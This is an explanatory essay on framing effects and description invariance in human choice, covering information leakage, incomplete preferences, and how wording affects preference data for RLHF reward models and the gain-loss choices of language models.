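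People tend to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty. To test whether listeners pick up on this, Sher and McKenzie gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one. They asked the participant to pour half the water into the empty cup, and then to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Participants didn't know what the experiment was about, but those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full.

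Sher and McKenzie also examined a framing effect with more at stake. Duchon and colleagues had found in 1989 that people playing research supervisors gave more money to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie studied how speakers choose between such descriptions. They told participants about a team whose members and achievements were either very impressive or very unimpressive, and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention the number of successes when the team was strong.

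A manager who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team. Suppose that half of all teams are strong, and that speakers mention successes for 80% of strong teams and 50% of weak ones. The probability that a team is strong, given that the speaker mentions its successes, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

If the speaker mentions failures instead, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.29. These figures are invented, but any such difference in how speakers talk would also shift the probability, so a manager who ignored the wording would be ignoring evidence.

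This shows only that listeners could be responding to information. In 2017, Leong and colleagues tested whether what people infer from the description causes the framing effect, again using a basketball player who either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. One group rated the player's value and showed the usual framing effect. A second group read one of the two descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" tended to give a lower estimate, which makes this player look better by comparison. Each member of a third group read the player's full record, both shots made and shots missed, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. Everyone in the third group read the same description of the player, but their ratings showed a similar difference depending on which description the person giving the estimate had read, so the inferences alone were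 enough to produce the effect.

One objection is that the experimenter assigns the wording at random, so it reveals nothing in the laboratory. But participants usually cannot know this, and inferring information from a speaker's choice of words serves them well elsewhere. Sher and McKenzie complain in an encyclopedia entry, *Framing Effects*, that researchers have treated frames as though the experimenter had surgically implanted them in people's heads.

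The defence does not apply to someone who knows that a coin toss decided the wording, or who already has the background facts that the wording might suggest. Leong and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player, as they should if the wording gave them little new information. The same people were as susceptible as anyone else to the framing of a medical treatment.

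Information leakage therefore explains attribute framing well, but McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established the same for risky-choice framing, the best-known framing effect. In the disease problem, both the sure programme and the gamble are described in the same frame, either as lives saved or as deaths. Information leakage would justify the usual pattern of choices only if speakers talked about lives saved when the sure programme really was the better choice, and about deaths when the gamble was. Sher and McKenzie reported some suggestive findings in 2008, but these do not establish that speakers do so.

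### Options that a person has not ranked

The remaining premise, called completeness, is that for any two options, a rational person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues find this implausible even for simple goods. A person may think a hat is worth somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price at which she would be indifferent between the hat and the money, and it is hard to see why rationality should require her to have one.

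In their example, someone scores flats for quietness and size, and thinks a point of quietness is worth between two and three points of size, but has no more precise view. Write (5, 5) for a flat that scores 5 for quietness and 5 for size. The table shows each flat's total score at both ends of her range. The last two flats are additions to the original example.

| Flat | Quietness counts double | Quietness counts triple |
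|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 15 | 20 |
| (4, 6) | 14 | 18 |
| (4, 7.5) | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| (4, 7.6) | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| (5, 4.9) | 14.9 | 19.9 |

The flat at (5, 5) scores higher than the one at (4, 6) at both ends of the range, so she should prefer it. But it scores lower than the flat at (4, 7.5) if quietness counts double and higher if quietness counts triple, so her values do not rank those two. She is not indifferent between them, because a small improvement to one would then make her prefer it, and improving (4, 7.5) to (4, 7.6) still leaves them unranked.

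Suppose she picks (5, 5) when an advertisement stresses quietness and (4, 7.5) when it stresses size. The advertisement changes her choice, but neither choice goes against her values. If the two programmes in the disease problem are unranked in the same way, a person can choose the sure one when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths, and neither choice has to be wrong. Incompleteness permits this pattern, but it does not explain why the wording pushes most people in the same direction.

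The usual defence of completeness is that people with gaps in their rankings can end up worse off after a series of choices. Suppose she starts with the flat (5, 5), swaps it for (4, 7.5), and then swaps that for (5, 4.9). Her values allow both swaps because they don't rank the two flats in either one. But she now has a flat that is just as quiet as her first but smaller, so she is worse off by her own standards. An agent who controlled the advertisements could lead her through both swaps.

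She can protect herself without completing her preferences. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people with incomplete preferences avoid harm if they keep what they have unless someone offers them something unambiguously better. Under that policy she refuses the first swap. Someone with the imprecise view of the hat would likewise pay no more than $10 for it but, once she owned it, would not sell it for less than $20. Behavioural economists call this gap between buying and selling prices the endowment effect. Mandler sees it as a consequence of rationality, though behavioural economists often treat it as an anomaly.

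*Choices without preferences* (2025) describes a second policy, which is to make an arbitrary choice and then stay consistent with it. If she decides that quietness counts 2.4 times as much as size, the three flats score 17, 17.1 and 16.9, so she accepts the first swap and refuses the second. This policy restores much of the case for description invariance that incompleteness seemed to weaken. An advertisement can influence her first choice, but after that she needs to treat equivalent descriptions alike. The policy fits experiments in which each person sees only one frame, but it does less to justify the choices of people who answer both versions of the disease problem in turn and still choose differently.

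Neither policy covers some pairs of choices, such as Tversky and Kahneman's paired money decisions, if a person considers each choice in isolation. A vague attitude to risk might justify either choice, but it cannot justify a combination that pays $10 less than another available combination at the same odds, because preferring more money to less requires no precise view about risk. McKenzie and colleagues accept this but doubt that such finely balanced pairs are common outside the laboratory. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that someone could construct a pair like this for almost anyone who takes decisions one at a time, but they did not show how often such pairs arise in everyday life.

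### Conflicting reasons

The most radical challenge is to the rule itself. In *Against extensionality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues that a rational person can evaluate an outcome differently under two frames while knowing that it is the same outcome. He does not defend the choices people make in the Asian disease problem, because he thinks participants in the classic experiments usually fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent, and back-pedal when someone points it out.

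His main example comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet cannot sail for Troy because there is no wind, and a prophet says that the goddess Artemis will relent only if Agamemnon, the commander, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

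Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He accepts that ordinary cyclical preferences, which violate transitivity, are irrational because they leave a person with no best option. He thinks Agamemnon's case is different because people always think of an outcome in some way, so their preferences are between framed outcomes, never bare ones. On this view, "following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" have separate places in Agamemnon's ranking, and the ranking contains no cycle.

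Bermúdez argues that such a ranking can be rational because a good decision-maker facing a complicated problem should take account of every reason that bears on it, and some reasons can be appreciated only under a particular frame. Agamemnon has to think as a commander to appreciate what he owes the fleet, and as a father to appreciate what he owes Iphigenia. If his conflicting preferences result from giving both obligations due weight, Bermúdez argues, they are rational because the process that produced them is rational.

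The weak point in this argument is the step from considering both frames to keeping both rankings. Agamemnon cannot obey the goddess without killing his daughter, so he eventually has to compare doing both with abandoning the expedition. Fisher, who has also written replies to Bermúdez, maintains that a perfectly rational person who knows that two descriptions refer to the same thing cannot hold inconsistent attitudes to it, because she would then be unable to make many ordinary decisions. On this view, Agamemnon must settle on a single ranking because he knows that the outcomes are identical.

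The philosopher Joe Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, suggests that the conflicting preferences hold only when other things are equal. Agamemnon would rather obey Artemis than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than kill his daughter, if in each case nothing else were at stake. He can hold both preferences without contradiction, just as someone can prefer cheap flats to expensive ones and central flats to remote ones. Neither preference determines what he should do when obeying Artemis means killing his daughter.

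Lau also uses Bermúdez's claim about framed outcomes against him. If frames are part of what people choose between, then Agamemnon ranks two different objects differently, which description invariance allows, so Bermúdez would not have found an exception to the rule. And unless something limits which frames count, the rule would again forbid nothing. Bermúdez confines rational framing effects to complex problems in which several values conflict, but that restricts when frames matter without settling which of them justify a different evaluation.

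His argument is more persuasive as advice about how to deliberate. He describes people who prefer an extra drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefer "having successfully resisted" to the drink. Thinking of the clear morning in the second way can help them refuse. Framing also strengthened self-control in a 1975 experiment by Mischel and Baker, in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Those told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs" waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those told to think about how the treats tasted. In the drinking case, though, satisfaction at having resisted is a further benefit of refusing. A person needs the frame to notice this benefit, but once she has noticed it, she can count it however someone describes the morning, so she needs only one ranking of the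 options.

In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie keep much of the appeal of Bermúdez's account without the conflicting rankings. They distinguish the words a person reads from the way she thinks about a problem, and note that description invariance concerns only the words. Agamemnon can evaluate his options as a commander or as a father. Each perspective gives a clear answer on its own, but he has no principle for deciding between them when they disagree. His overall ranking therefore has a gap where Bermúdez sees two opposed preferences. He still needs to consider both sides to understand what is at stake, and if a description leads him to dwell on one side, his choice may depend on the wording without contradicting any ranking he holds.

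This reading fits the play better than a pair of settled preferences does, since Agamemnon himself asks which course is worse. But he still has to weigh his duties, which is the hardest part of the problem. So does the student in Sher and McKenzie's example, whom Jean-Paul Sartre described as torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. The student has to do one or the other, and the standard formal theories give him no way to weigh his duties, because they assume that he has already done so.

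## Measuring preferences that change with the wording

A gap in someone's ranking is also a problem for anyone trying to measure that ranking. A health agency that asks the public to choose between the two disease programmes may get one answer when it asks about lives saved and another when it asks about deaths. It then has to decide which answer, if either, to act on. Developers of AI systems have the same problem on a larger scale, because they train those systems on people's judgements about which of two responses is better.

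### Choice functions with frames

Economists usually infer people's preferences directly from their choices. The economist B. Douglas Bernheim explains that if a person's choices meet a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference, then "she strictly prefers x to y" is equivalent to "she picks x, and not y, when offered the two". This inference fails if she picks x under one description and y under another.

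Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, deal with this by writing the frame into the choice. Their function c(A, f) gives the option that a person picks from a menu A in a frame f. They use "frame" broadly, for any observable information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A person who shows the usual pattern in the disease problem has these two choices:

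c({sure, gamble}, lives saved) = sure

c({sure, gamble}, deaths) = gamble

Description invariance requires c(A, f) = c(A, f′) whenever f and f′ are equivalent descriptions of the options in A.

An economist could ignore the frames and list every option that the person picks from a menu in at least one frame. Salant and Rubinstein identify conditions under which such a list looks like the choices of someone with a single transitive ranking. But the list doesn't show which frame led to which choice, and economists need that information for their models. In the disease problem, the list contains both programmes, and it would also contain both for someone with the opposite pattern, who gambles when reading about lives saved and plays safe when reading about deaths.

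The function c(A, f) records what people choose, but not which option is better for them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule under which, roughly, x counts as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Someone with the usual pattern chooses each disease programme once while the other is available, so the rule doesn't rank the two programmes. Under weak assumptions, the rule never ranks options in a circle. Bernheim and Rangel also show that it is the most discerning criterion that never overrules a person's choices.

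Because the rule never overrules a choice, it can fail to rank an obviously better option above a worse one. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired money decisions, many people chose A and D from the two-part page, although B and C is the better pair. If that page counts as a frame, the rule cannot rank B and C above A and D for those people. An analyst could restore the ranking by discarding choices made from the two-part page, but would need evidence that people had misunderstood their options. Adding frames also makes the rule less informative, because a new frame can remove a ranking but never create one. DeKay reversed the usual framing effect just by changing which half of each outcome he mentioned, so an analyst who admits every possible wording may have few rankings left.

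The rule applies to each person's preferences separately, so an analyst needs each person's answers under every frame. An analyst who treated the public as a single chooser would leave the disease programmes unranked, even though most of McKenzie and colleagues' participants chose the same programme under both frames.

### Fitting a reward model to the answers

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Further training then steers the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe the usual way to fit the scores. It relies on a logistic formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, in which option i has a score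 s_i and the probability that a person prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded answers most probable. If a share p of people prefer i to j, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula has no term for the frame, so each option gets one score however the question is worded.

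The 1981 answers to the disease problem illustrate the consequence. The calculation is hypothetical, since Tversky and Kahneman were not training a reward model.

| Labels used for fitting | Share choosing the sure programme | Score gap in favour of the sure programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame only | 72% | +0.94 |
| Loss frame only | 22% | −1.27 |
| Equal mix | 47% | −0.12 |

The sure programme scores higher than the gamble only if gain-frame labels make up more than 56% of the total, because 0.56 × 72% + 0.44 × 22% = 50%. That proportion might depend only on how someone happened to write the questions. Collecting more labels in an equal mix would only make the estimate of the −0.12 gap more precise. A gap that small also looks like a near tie, although each group of students had a clear majority.

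A reward model for a language model takes the text of the user's request as input, so it can score the same option differently when the wording changes. If the request contains the frame, the reward model may learn both the +0.94 and the −1.27 and pass the framing effect on to the language model it trains. If the frame is only in the instructions to the people comparing the options, the reward model can learn only the average, because those instructions are not part of its input.

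Reward models can also show framing effects of their own. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores these models gave to tokens (words or parts of words) as answers to one prompt about the best thing and another about the worst. The scores did not show the pattern expected if the models treated the two questions as opposites, in which tokens that score high on one prompt score low on the other.

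### How wording changes the labels people give

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the question alone can change people's labels. Participants learnt the scoring of a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid to make a delivery, then compared pairs of short routes. Three groups of nine people each answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

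The question about outcomes made people's answers follow the points earned along each route more closely, a small but statistically significant effect. The question about decision-making moved answers towards the routes with fewer mistakes, but by so little that it could have been chance. Still, both sets of labels produced reward functions that led to near-perfect play more often than the labels from the plain question did. In a version of the game with random tunnels, neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one had a significant unintended effect.

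These results don't show people violating description invariance, because the three questions ask about different things. Winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. But a data set may record only which route a person preferred, so someone who later trains a model on it has to guess what people meant by their answers.

More recent work looks at wordings that are closer to equivalent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed an existing data set in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests they judged to have the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. In a small follow-up survey with minimal changes of wording, about 13% of participants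 gave inconsistent scores.

In the most striking case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in tampering with a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But one request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, so a reader could reasonably have seen different intentions behind them. It is easier to be sure that two descriptions are equivalent when they contain complementary numbers, as in the disease problem.

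People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in a second data set, where one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The people who rated harmfulness never saw the same request twice, so it is unclear how much of the 16.7% comes from wording and how much from ordinary inconsistency. A better test would repeat some questions word for word and reword others, then compare how often people's answers changed in each case.

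### Framing effects in language models

Language models now make many of the judgements that people used to make, including comparisons between responses, and many people ask them for advice. Three studies from 2026 tested whether the models' answers depend on whether options are described as gains or losses, and the results seem to conflict.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were much more sensitive. The other 13 were open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, including six partly trained versions. Comparisons within these families suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of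 the difference.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice about 240 decisions in health, finance, careers and law. For example, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup, and mentions either a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance that it will not. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Changing the frame changed the answer in 32.4% of cases:

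| Model | Answers that changed with the frame |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Almost all the changes (98.1%) were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" in the gain frame to "no" in the loss frame. Only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". Zhang and colleagues also measured ordinary inconsistency by asking three of the models conversational versions of the questions several times. Answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between identical wordings, compared with 34.3% between opposite frames, so randomness explains only a small part of the effect.

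The difference between the two studies' results is more likely due to their tasks than to their models, since both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ge and colleagues included a choice between an 80% chance of gaining 5,000 and a sure gain of 3,500. A model can multiply 5,000 by 0.8 to calculate that the gamble is worth 4,000 on average. The startup question gives no payoffs, so a model cannot answer it by arithmetic, and a slight shift in emphasis may be enough to change the answer from "uncertain" to "no". The wording may also suggest how worried the user is, which a good adviser could reasonably take into account. Neither study tested this explanation by adding payoffs to the questions about advice.

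Ge and colleagues also meant something different by framing. Their loss version replaced gains with losses of the same size, so the choice was between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 3,500. These are different outcomes, and a model that maximises its average payoff should take the gamble in the gain version and the sure loss in the loss version. Their consistency measure therefore gives a perfect score to anyone who switches options between the two versions, including someone who takes the sure gain and then gambles to avoid the loss, as prospect theory predicts. The reasoning models' choices did closely match those of a payoff maximiser, but this is better evidence that they can calculate averages than that they follow description invariance.

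Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used choices much closer to the disease problem. Six models chose between keeping a third of 600 people, hectares or other units for certain and gambling on keeping all of them. All six had to answer directly, so Gemini's thinking step was turned off. Every model chose the sure option less often in the loss frame, by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41 for GPT-4o, 60 for GPT-4o-mini, 62 for GPT-4.1, 69 for Qwen3 235B and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Four of these gaps exceed the 50-point gap among students in the original study. As in the original problem, the description of the sure option gave either the number kept or the number lost, but not both, so the missing information may explain part of each gap.

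The models could also read up to four cards with more information about the options before choosing. Reading two cards reduced the gap in every model, but most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the models may have had a new reason to choose the safe option. GPT-4o-mini's gap rose back to 66 points with four cards.

The broadest test, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), covers 82 models from 11 families. Each prompt described a hypothetical vote by all living people. Those who choose A survive, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the question stressed that choosing A guarantees survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B. The second version doesn't state that A is safe, so the reader has to infer it. It may also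 make other voters seem more likely to choose B, which would give someone who cares about them more reason to choose B too. The result shows how much wording affects these models' choices, but it is weaker evidence of a strict violation of description invariance.

The newest models named in the three gain and loss studies are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers have since released more capable models, and these rates may not apply to them.

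### Remedies and what they assume

There are several ways to get a usable answer from people or models whose choices depend on the wording. Each relies on an assumption about why the answers differ.

| Remedy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Use one standard wording | The differences come from the format, and one format is a fair basis for the choice |
| Show both wordings together | People overlook something in one frame and would settle on one answer if they saw both |
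| Average over wordings | Each wording pushes answers away from a real preference, and the pushes cancel out |
| Keep only preferences that survive rewording | Stable answers reflect preferences, while unstable ones give no usable ranking |
| Ask for reasons | People answer before they have thought about the options |

Rewriting questions in a standard wording applies Tversky and Kahneman's idea of a canonical representation. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models by stating every probability in both forms, for example as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The rate of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, compared with 22.8% when the models were told to ignore the framing. Part of this reduction is guaranteed, because the standard wording turns both versions of a question into the same text, so only random variation can make the answers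 differ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes the models' advice consistent but doesn't show that the advice is good.

Someone also has to choose the standard, and even full descriptions can differ in emphasis. In DeKay's experiment, participants chose the sure option 75% of the time under the full gain description and 65% of the time under the full loss description. A reward model fitted to either set of answers would score the sure option higher, by 1.10 with the gain description and 0.62 with the loss description.

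Showing people or models both wordings works well when they would correct themselves after noticing the other one. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) instructed eight fairly small language models to consider the opposite wording of a question about social stereotypes, derive guidelines for a fair answer and revise their first response. On one benchmark, this reduced the difference in bias between the two wordings by 92%. Hearing competing frames also weakens framing effects in people, but few of McKenzie and colleagues' participants changed an answer after seeing the two beef labels side by side.

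Averaging is easy, but there is no particular reason to treat an equal mix of wordings as neutral, and in the disease example a slightly different mix reverses the result. The errors also may not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated harm less consistently also gave lower ratings, by 13 points on average. They do accept averaging for some answers. If a person prefers one response in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, that share can be a fair measure of a weak preference.

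Developers can apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule to training data by keeping only the preferences that stay the same when the options are reworded. This avoids inventing a ranking for the disease programmes, but it also removes difficult cases, where an AI system may most need guidance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly tests models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better", because milder preferences were less stable over time. Filtering can also change the majority view. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people, the majority view of whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6% of requests. They leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

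Asking for reasons can change the answer as well as explain it. Most of Ge and colleagues' models chose more like payoff maximisers when they had to add a one-sentence explanation, but a longer mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. With people, reasons are perhaps more useful for finding out why answers differ. A patient who says that the doctor sounded worried has inferred something from the wording, so the remedy is to tell her directly what the doctor thinks. Someone who gives a good reason for each option may have incomplete preferences, and a standard wording would then hide the incompleteness without resolving it.

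Reasons can also show that people interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take a "helpful" response to mean an informative one, while another takes it to mean an emotionally supportive one. Each can answer consistently under every wording, so rewording the question would not reveal that their answers measure different things.
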